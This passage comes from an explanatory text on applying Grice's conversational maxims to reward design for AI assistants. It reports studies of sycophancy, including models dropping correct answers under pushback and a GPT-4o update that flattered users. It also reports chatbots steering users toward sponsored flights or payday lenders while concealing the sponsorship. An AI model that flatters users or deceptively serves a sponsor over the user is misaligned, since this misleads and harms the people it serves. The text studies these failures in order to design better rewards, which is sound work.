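To check the trained model, a developer can sort its answers into confident and hedged, and right and wrong. Plain statements should count as confident, because users treat them that way. Ulmer and colleagues use a measure called Yule's $Y$, which compares the counts:

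$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{C_r H_w} - \sqrt{C_w H_r}}{\sqrt{C_r H_w} + \sqrt{C_w H_r}}$$

$C$ and $H$ are the numbers of confident and hedged answers, and the subscripts $r$ and $w$ mean right and wrong. If a model gives 40 confident right answers, 10 confident wrong ones, 10 hedged right ones and 40 hedged wrong ones, $Y$ is 0.6. $Y$ is 1 when the model hedges all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and 0 when hedges are unrelated to errors. If a model hedges everything, there are no confident answers to compare and $Y$ is undefined, so an undefined value can be a sign of excessive hedging.

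The developer can also vary the evidence. Suppose the model has to answer a question about a museum's Monday opening hours from a leaflet. If the leaflet gives the Monday hours, the model should state them plainly. If it gives hours only for the rest of the week, the model should say that the leaflet doesn't cover Mondays. Testing both versions penalizes a model that always hedges as well as one that never does.

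## Relation: pleasing the user instead of meeting the need

Grice left "be relevant" undefined, and later theorists have not supplied a usable measure. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson built a theory of communication on relevance, in which a remark is more relevant the more useful conclusions it gives the hearer and the less effort it takes to understand. Critics object that nobody can measure relevance in that sense. A judge that scores relation therefore has to use a narrower definition, and the person who wrote the rubric may have chosen one without noticing.

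### Four readings of "be relevant"

A reward can define a relevant answer as one that is on topic, one that answers the question asked, one that serves the goal behind the question, or one that pleases the asker. Suppose a traveller writes, "My flight leaves at 3:00, so I'm getting the 2:10 train to the airport. Which platform?" The train arrives at 2:40, too late for the flight. The table ranks four invented answers under each definition, with 1 as the best.

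| Answer | On topic | Answers the question | Serves the goal | Pleases the asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Airport trains run every half hour." | Passes | Fails | 2 | 3 |
| "Platform 4." | Passes | Passes | 3 | 2 |
| "The 2:10 gets in too late. Take the 12:40 from platform 6." | Passes | Fails | 1 | 4 |
| "What a well-planned trip! You'll have plenty of time." | Passes | Fails | 4 | 1 |

A judge that checks only the topic can't separate these answers, and one that checks the literal question picks "Platform 4", which sends the traveller to the wrong train. The last two columns are exact opposites only because the traveller has made a mistake. If the 2:10 arrived in good time, the most useful answer would probably please her too. Ratings from satisfied users can therefore look like a good measure of relevance as long as the users aren't mistaken about anything.

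Most developers want answers that serve the user's goal, which is relevance in the sense of benefit to the listener. But the judge has to infer that goal, whereas a thumbs-up button is enough to find out whether an answer pleased the user. Miehling and colleagues' first relation requirement mixes two of the readings of relevance, directness and helpfulness. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by writing the user's goal into the criterion for each prompt, or by having the judge state the goal before it reads the answer.

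### What people's preferences reward

Sycophancy is the habit of pleasing users at the expense of truth or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

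Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in people's preferences. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features and used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

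In principle, training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. If a developer trains a model to its optimum with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting version, and agreeing earns $\Delta$ more than correcting the user, then

$$\frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_0(\text{agree})}{P_0(\text{correct})}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability. Suppose that people choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreeing rise about 7.4-fold, so a model that started out agreeing 20% of the time would end up agreeing 65% of the time.

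How much harm this does depends on whether people favour agreement when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. Their automatic grader matched human labels on about 92% of 299 test items. They used it to compare preferred and rejected replies in three public datasets.

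| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (live users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was usually weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as with valid factual claims. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case, because its users favoured agreement most clearly when someone held an invalid view of a moral or personal matter. Even when the data is harmless, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general if most of the claims in the dataset are true.

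### How much preference training adds

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) suggests that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, because sycophancy did not jump when that stage began. The study tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from every stage. Its three benchmarks measured how often models gave up correct answers under rebuttal, agreed with the user's opinions, and gave flattering personal advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of the previous stage, in which models imitate example answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training.

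Yang and colleagues can't fully rule out preferences as a cause of the problem, because other models wrote many of the example answers, and preference training had already shaped those models.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model, trained only to predict text, already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objects came mostly from later training. After a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models they could measure mostly kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had weakly favoured,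 and between 6% and 52% of those they had favoured most strongly.

Here too, preference training did not consistently cause the problem. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on example answers gave in to users most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every training stage.

The two papers report different results for base models under pressure, with Yang and colleagues finding that all the base models they tested gave in at high rates. This may be because their rebuttals escalated to include justifications and citations, which a bare objection lacks. Either way, a developer can't assume that the starting model is neutral. A relation criterion that only avoids rewarding agreement will leave the existing habit of giving in unchanged, so the reward has to favour justified correction.

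A badly worded rubric can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to lead judges to favour sycophancy, and had a model write rubrics for them. The prompt didn't mention agreement, but the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

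They then trained a small Llama model on each rubric and on its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics and 36.9% with their opposites. It was higher with the rubric in all 20 pairs, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so rewarding a pleasant quality does not always produce sycophancy. A Gricean rubric could encourage it if the relation criterion asks for a "supportive" answer without adding that support may include disagreement.

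### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

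A thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased the user at that moment. The traveller would probably give one to the reply that praised her planning, because she has not missed her flight yet. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The pre-release checks had the same weakness. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because users had liked it. It later promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

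OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights of the signals or a comparison with the new signal removed, so readers can't tell from its account how much of the change came from the ratings. The account is consistent with the problem with weighted sums, where adding a term reduces the influence of the others unless the developer rebalances them.

OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect in 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before each query. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. This complicates a reward based on the user's goal, because the facts that help a model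 work out what someone needs also reveal what that person would like to hear.

### Questions that a single-reply reward discourages

Sometimes the model can't know what would serve the user until it asks. Suppose it guesses the user's meaning correctly with probability $p$, a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and having to answer a question reduces the value to the user by $c$. If a judge scores only the next reply, by whether it delivers the right result, guessing earns $p$ on average and asking earns nothing, so the model should never ask. If the reward depends on how the conversation ends, asking earns $1 - c$, so the model should ask whenever $p$ is below $1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, that means asking when it is less than 80% sure.

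People use such questions, along with brief signals of understanding, to establish what they both know and mean, which linguists call grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three grounding acts: clarifying questions ("Did you mean...?"), follow-up questions that ask for more, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took conversations in emotional support, language teaching and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next turn from the same history the human expert had seen. The model's turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, the human experts asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of turns and a clarifying question in 3.1%, compared with 10.8% and 0% for GPT-3.5.

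Shaikh and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it at intervals. Training on example answers had no clear effect on how well its placement of grounding acts matched people's. With further preference training, the match got steadily worse for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. However, the preference-trained model acknowledged the user more often than the version before it. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human feedback, agreement with people on where the acts belonged fell by about 40%, and the acts became 7% to 12% less common.

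The preference data probably explains this. In the dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. A model chose the preferred answers, which shows that an automatic judge can also be biased against answers containing questions.

With a prompt that encouraged all three acts, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of turns, well above the human rate. It also began to ask clarifying questions, but these coincided with people's clarifying questions slightly less often than chance would predict. These models are old, and emotional support calls for more questions than most requests to an assistant do. Even so, the result is a reason to avoid a criterion that gives credit for any question.

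### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for its estimated effect on later turns. For a reply $m$ to the conversation so far, $h$, and a user with goal $g$, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

where $f$ is a possible continuation of the conversation and $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over such continuations. The method estimates this average by simulation.

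1. Give a language model a hidden goal, such as a particular article it wants written, and have it play the user.
2. Have the assistant propose several replies to the user's latest message.
3. Continue the conversation from each reply for a few turns. Two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computing cost.
4. Score each resulting conversation. The score $R^*$ adds the quality of the final product, compared with a reference solution, to a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was. It then subtracts a penalty for length, capped at 1.
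5. Train the assistant to prefer the replies with the higher average scores.

In one of their coding examples, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked which options the user wanted. An ordinary judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code because it looked more complete, but the question scored higher in the simulated conversations because it led to a correct program.

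Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way for three tasks. The last column gives results for the version that kept generating new simulated conversations during training.

| Task and measure | Original model | Original model, prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
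| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The conversations also became shorter. In mathematics, the assistant wrote about 2,400 tokens per conversation instead of 3,400.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A CollabLLM user complained about having to repeat information.

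The study is good evidence that looking ahead helps with writing, where people often discover what they want as they go. The method is harder to apply elsewhere because training needs a reference solution for each goal. The simulated user may also be more patient than a person, and the rating for engagement could reward chat for its own sake. Measuring satisfaction can favour flattery even when it is done at the end of a conversation.

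### Testing for false beliefs and missing facts

To test for sycophancy, a developer can state a false belief and see whether the answer bends. The same questions should appear in several versions:

- with no opinion from the user, for comparison
- with a false belief, and separately with a true one
- with an objection after a correct answer, first without a reason and then naming a wrong alternative
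- with an objection after a wrong answer that gives a sound reason

The last version matters because backing down is sometimes right. DeVilling describes a model that made up the current time in Tokyo and withdrew it when the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. A model that never backs down would pass the other objection tests but fail this one.

Counting changed answers can also mistake stubbornness for good judgement. Yao and colleagues measure how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one before and after the suggestion $s$:

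$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p(\text{own})}{p(\text{suggested})} - \log\frac{p(\text{own} \mid s)}{p(\text{suggested} \mid s)}$$

The suggestion can replace the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer 90% and the suggested one 5%, a lead of 2.9 in log-odds. Another gives them 60% and 30%, a lead of 0.7. A push of 1 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, although the user influenced both equally. The same push toward a correct answer would also fail to change the first model's answer. Developers should therefore compare models on questions where their original leads were similar.

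How users express their views also affects sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. A test with only polite, open-minded users would miss much of the problem.

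The versions with true beliefs guard against unwanted correction. A reward that simply subtracts points for agreement could teach a model to dispute accurate claims, personal tastes or a user's account of their own feelings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a gentler method, which prevents agreement from rising during preference training while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. But it targets only the increase, so it would not remove sycophancy the starting model already had.

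A developer can test whether a model asks for missing facts by leaving out an essential one. For example, the model needs a flight time to answer "Which train should I take to catch my flight?" If the user has not given one, the model should ask for it, and a question about luggage should not count. If the message includes the time, the model should answer. In another version, the user gives the time several turns earlier, so asking again is a failure.

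Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on questions about short texts, for which CollabLLM had no special training. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. If a needless clarifying question is as bad as a missed one, this change is an improvement overall only when more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous. For an assistant that mostly receives clear requests, the developer should increase the penalty for asking, except where a wrong guess could do serious harm.

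## Whether a user and an assistant share a purpose

Rewarding an answer for serving the user's goal assumes that whoever sets the reward wants the user to reach that goal. A traveller wants a cheap flight, but the travel site that runs the assistant may earn more from an expensive one. Under Grice's cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. If the two sides don't accept a common purpose, it is unclear what an answer must do to follow the maxims.

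### How much common purpose Grice asks for

Grice requires only that participants have a common purpose "or at least a mutually accepted direction", which can be very loose in casual talk. He compares conversation to two people mending a car. They share the immediate aim of getting it to run, although each may plan to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. For a chat over a garden wall, he says the shared aim is only that each person temporarily adopts the other's passing interests.

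For a while Grice thought conversation was a kind of unwritten contract, in which each person's contributions depend on the other's and neither simply walks off. He gave this up because it doesn't fit quarrels or letters well, and because a speaker who is obscure or irrelevant seems to let himself down more than his audience. He hoped instead to show that following the maxims is reasonable.

By this standard, a traveller and a travel site's assistant usually do have a common purpose, since both sides want a booking. The site also wants a larger commission, but Grice allows ultimate aims to conflict, as when someone helps repair a car while planning to drive off in it alone. The commission differs from that case because it gives the site a reason to change the assistant's answer, whereas the helper still has every reason to hand over the right screws.

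Grice later discussed cross-examination in court, where the participants have even less in common. Speranza (2010), in *Grice, Cross-Examined*, quotes his remarks that even the common objectives are spurious there and the exchange only simulates cooperation. Grice says it still honours the cooperative principle, at least to the extent of "aping its application". Kramer, a reader whose reply Speranza prints, thinks the relevant conversation is between the witness and the jury, with the lawyers enforcing the maxims on the jury's behalf. They enforce the demand for adequate evidence by objecting to hearsay, relation by objecting to irrelevance, and quantity by using cross-examination to bring out whatever the witness left unsaid.

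If Kramer is right, a court can hold a hostile witness to the maxims without any shared purpose, because someone else has the power and the motive to enforce them. A training reward might hold an assistant to them in the same way. But the enforcer in court works for the other side, whereas the company that trains an assistant also profits from what the assistant says.

### Whether the maxims need a common purpose at all

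Some critics think Grice asked for too much. Kasher, in *Rationality and Pragmatics*, calls the cooperative principle "dubious" and derives the maxims from rationality alone. On his principle, a speaker with a goal that only speech can achieve chooses the words that seem likely to achieve it most effectively and at the least cost. The maxims of quantity follow easily, while quality and manner need further assumptions about human nature. Kasher also uses cost to explain a well-known counterexample, a community in Madagascar whose members deliberately give less information than a listener seems to need. He suggests that they treat commitment to a claim as a cost and try to limit it. Davies likewise concludes that linguists who borrow from Grice should borrow his idea of rationality.

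In *Relevance*, first published in 1986, Sperber and Wilson (1996) argue that a speaker and a willing hearer need share only one purpose, which is that the hearer recognise what the speaker means to convey. People often share more than that, and hearers can use this fact as they use any other context. Someone who withholds information that the hearer would want may well deserve blame, but not for violating a principle of communication.

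A 1987 commentary compares this position to claiming that a driver presses the accelerator only to put more petrol into the carburettor. The driver does that, but to speed up and arrive sooner. Similarly, the commentary argues, a hearer can't recognise what a speaker intends without seeing which common purposes the remark might serve.

The critics may well be right about how people understand one another, but their theories aren't enough for a developer to define a reward. Kasher's principle makes the maxims serve the speaker's goals. True and sufficient speech is the rational way to inform someone, but the easiest effective way to sell a ticket may be a true sentence that doesn't mention the lower fare. An advertisement meets Sperber and Wilson's condition if the user understands it. The maxims protect the user only if the speaker's goals include the user's, which neither theory requires.

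### What diverging interests do to conversation

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information survives when a speaker's interests differ from the hearer's. They modelled cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and that the hearer cannot check. In the standard case, the speaker knows a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The hearer takes an action $a$ and wants it to equal $\theta$, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a bias $b$:

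$$U_{\text{hearer}} = -(a-\theta)^2 \qquad\qquad U_{\text{speaker}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

Suppose an assistant knows how many terabytes of storage a user needs, and its owner wants the user to buy 0.1 terabytes more. If the user believed any figure the assistant gave, the owner would do best to have it add 0.1. A user who knew this would subtract 0.1, the owner would then do better to have it add 0.2, and so on, so the user can't trust any exact figure.

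Vague messages can survive, because exaggerating then means jumping a whole category. If the assistant can say only "small" or "large", the user responds to each by buying the middle of that range. At the boundary between two categories, the speaker must be equally happy with either message. For that to hold, each category has to be longer than the one below it by $4b$. If the shortest has length $\ell$ and there are $N$ of them, their lengths add up to 1:

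$$N\ell + 2N(N-1)b = 1$$

Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ distinct messages are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. The table gives the most informative outcome for several biases. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the hearer's action and the best action.

| Bias $b$ | Most distinct messages | Upper limits of the categories | Hearer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74, 1 | 0.06 |
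| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47, 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |

With a bias of 0.1, a user who needs 0.35 terabytes and a user who needs 0.9 both hear "large" and buy 0.65. At a bias of 0.25, the user learns nothing from asking. The seller would also be better off on average if it could commit to telling the truth, because the user would then buy the right amount every time and the seller would miss out only on the extra 0.1.

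A user who doesn't know about the bias and takes the figure at face value buys 0.1 terabytes too much every time. That error is smaller than the 0.18 terabytes of a user who knows the seller's interest and discounts what she hears. In this model, telling users about a small bias can leave them worse informed, unless it also makes the speaker more honest.

Real users have protections that the model leaves out. They can look up prices, go elsewhere after a bad experience and complain to a regulator. These protections are weakest on questions users can't easily check, where they depend on an assistant most.

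### Who stands behind an assistant

At least four parties can have an interest in the same answer. The user wants help. The model's developer wants people to use it, pay for it and trust it. A business such as a travel site may build an assistant on the model and write the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. An advertiser may pay to have its product chosen.

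A user sees only the assistant, not any other party that influences what it says. If an assistant says "I'd take the 9:40," a traveller who presumes that it is cooperating will infer that the 9:40 suits her best. If the assistant recommended it because a sponsor paid, that implicature is false, even though the sentence may be literally true.

Advertising in chatbots has grown quickly. In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025). The company began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By October 21 it had announced ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Ads appear only on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI said in August that ads were bringing in money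 at a rate of $1 billion a year. Its head of advertising has said that roughly 20% of queries have direct commercial intent, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*.

OpenAI lists "answer independence" among its advertising principles. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of how chatbots earn money, notes that both OpenAI and Microsoft say sponsored content should stay distinct from ordinary answers and not influence them. If they keep to this, the conflict of interest will be confined to the sponsored content.

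The distinction may become harder to make. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses in September and said in October that it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to deal with consumers in ChatGPT. One developer's promise about its own chatbot also doesn't determine what a travel site's assistant will recommend.

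### Seven conflicts of interest, tested on flight bookings

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Grice's maxims to work out how a sponsor could distort an assistant's answers. They defined relevance as improving the user's next decision, as in the mushroom experiment, and arrived at seven scenarios.

| Situation | What serves the company | Maxims at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good products, with the sponsored one dearer | Recommend the dearer one | Relation |
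| The user asks to buy from a seller that is not a sponsor | Bring up the sponsor | Relation |
| The user wants to compare a sponsored and an unsponsored product | Lie, or use flowery language | Quality, manner |
| The assistant recommends a sponsored product | Keep quiet about the sponsorship | Quantity, manner |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Hide the flaw | Quantity, manner |
| The assistant can do a task that a sponsor also does | Send the user to the sponsor | Manner |
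| A sponsored service is relevant but likely to harm the user | Recommend it | Relation |

The last column shows how loosely faults correspond to maxims. When Wu and colleagues ran the tests, they counted mentioning the sponsor as a breach of quantity, and recommending a harmful service as a breach of quality as well.

In the main test, each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested but did not require favouring certain airlines, which the researchers chose at random for each trial. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a much cheaper one. The researchers tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Details such as occupation indicated whether the user was well off or disadvantaged.

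Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of well-off users and 48.6% of disadvantaged users. Reasoning before answering widened the gap. It raised the rate by 17.5 points for well-off users, while the average 9.0-point fall for disadvantaged users was within the margin of error. Rewording the system prompt made no significant difference.

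In further tests, Wu and colleagues had users ask to book a particular unsponsored flight, ask for help with a mathematics problem the model could solve, or describe serious money troubles. The sponsors were airlines, study services and payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Raised a sponsored flight without clearly disclosing the sponsorship | Promoted a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
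|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

The third column covers only answers that mentioned a sponsored flight the user hadn't asked about. Its ranges span user types and reasoning settings. No model behaved well throughout. Claude 4.5 Opus did best with the flights and the loans but almost never disclosed a sponsorship.

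The results on truth matter most for a Gricean reward, because a reward that checked only literal truth would have missed nearly all of the ways the models favoured sponsors. Wu and colleagues found no false statement about the price, duration or stops of any flight. But Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more positively about 95% of the time. The researchers assigned the sponsors at random, so a neutral source could have done this at most half the time. Across all models, about 21% of the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight concealed prices and 65% concealed the sponsorship.

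The models did more than follow instructions. The flight prompt left the choice open, and the instruction in the loan prompt was to promote lenders only when doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that sent a person in financial distress to a payday lender violated that condition.

Wu and colleagues also asked what drove the choice between flights. They told the model the user's wealth $w$ and the site's commission rate $r$, and fitted its choices to

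$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A high $\beta$ means a model responds to the cost to the user, and a high $\gamma$ means it responds to the site's commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. They still recommended the more expensive flight 21.4% of the time when the user could afford only the cheaper one.

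Telling the models whose interests to serve had limited success. Most shifted in the intended direction, but many still fell well short of serving only the user. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored flights more often under almost every such instruction, and their rates were above 90% in many cases where the prompt told them to act only for the customer.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study. The researchers named the sponsor in the prompt and did not train any model to favour it. A company that added commissions to a training reward could build the preference into the model itself, so it would not appear in the prompt.

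### Stating the purpose

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, although the study counted these promotions with a simple keyword search.

In this set-up, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Even with a 20% commission, the highest rate either team tested, the site would gain less than the user would lose. An assistant that valued a dollar to the site as much as a dollar to the user would always choose the cheaper flight. The models' choices did not give the two parties equal weight.

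Maier and colleagues then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| Request | Sponsored flight recommended (open models) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

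They attribute the effect to the table and recommend teaching people to ask for one. But in the two most effective requests, the user tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the request that doesn't ask for a table works almost as well. Most of the effect may therefore come from stating what the user wants. This works for flights because the aim fits in a sentence, but the person in financial distress may not know which question to ask.

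*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) also supports stating the aim. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that norms of quantity, quality, relation and manner hold to some degree in every kind of conversation, which is a good reason to build assistants that follow them. But the maxims don't determine what a good answer is until someone specifies the setting and its purpose, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask of each domain, "linguistic cooperation *to what end*?"

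One of their examples is science, where a journal article needs precise language and support for nearly every claim. A school textbook may simplify because its purpose is to give beginners a basic understanding, and scientists swapping ideas may offer untested hunches. The maxim of quality requires adequate evidence in all these settings, but what counts as adequate differs between them.

How much evidence a claim needs can also depend on whose interests are at stake. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the philosopher Heather Douglas on how much evidence scientists should demand before they declare a chemical toxic. A very high standard protects producers from false alarms, but it exposes consumers to more chemicals that are wrongly treated as safe. When a judge grading an answer about such a chemical decides whether the evidence is adequate, it sides with one group or the other, even if the rubric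 mentions neither.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that truth is the wrong test for some utterances. A statement about the weather is good if it matches the weather, whereas advice is good if following it would achieve a goal the listener has reason to pursue. Checking the departure time is therefore not enough to grade a recommendation to take the 9:40.

### A wish now and a longer interest

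Even without a sponsor, a user can have conflicting purposes. Someone who asks at midnight for help writing a furious resignation letter may want to keep the job by morning. Sycophancy involves the same conflict, because it pleases users when they rate an answer but may not serve what they want later.

Grice's principle refers to the purpose that both parties accept, and the user in this example has accepted only the writing of the letter. An assistant that quietly wrote a weak letter to protect her would violate the maxims in the way most likely to mislead. It could instead write the letter well and add that it might be worth waiting until morning. The user can then accept or reject the longer-term purpose. A rubric could reward openly mentioning a serious longer-term risk once, and penalize both covert sabotage and repeated warnings.

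Deciding which risks are serious enough is hard. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, suggests considering how severe and how likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects only the user or other people too. By these tests, an assistant could answer a question about vaping and mention the health risks, but refuse to help with self-harm.

### An assistant that may have no purposes

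Grice wrote about participants who each recognise a common purpose. A language model may not have purposes, and if it has none, it cannot share one with a user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel remain agnostic about whether language models could have minds, and prefer to read their own claims without assuming that these systems do.

Users can still draw the inferences that Grice described even if an assistant has no aims. A road sign has no aims either, but a driver who sees "Garage ahead" reasonably infers that the garage sells petrol, because she assumes that someone put the sign there to help drivers. Users could treat an assistant's answers in the same way and presume that the people who built and deployed it are being cooperative, though how well founded that presumption is depends on those people's motives.

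The comparison with a hostile witness also fails here, because the witness has his own reasons to mislead the jury and an assistant without purposes would have none. Whom such an assistant served would depend on its training and its prompt. In the flight tests, one request in the prompt was often enough to change whom the assistant served.

Doubt about whether a user and an assistant share a purpose mainly affects how the reward should treat what the assistant says about itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of a system that claims to be angry, since the claim presupposes a mental state, and of one that makes promises it has no memory or ability to keep. A quality criterion should treat "I really want you to have a great trip" as a claim that lacks evidence. The reward also need not treat the user and the assistant as equals, since the extra maxim that Panfili and colleagues proposed already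 gives the human priority.

### Designing a shared purpose

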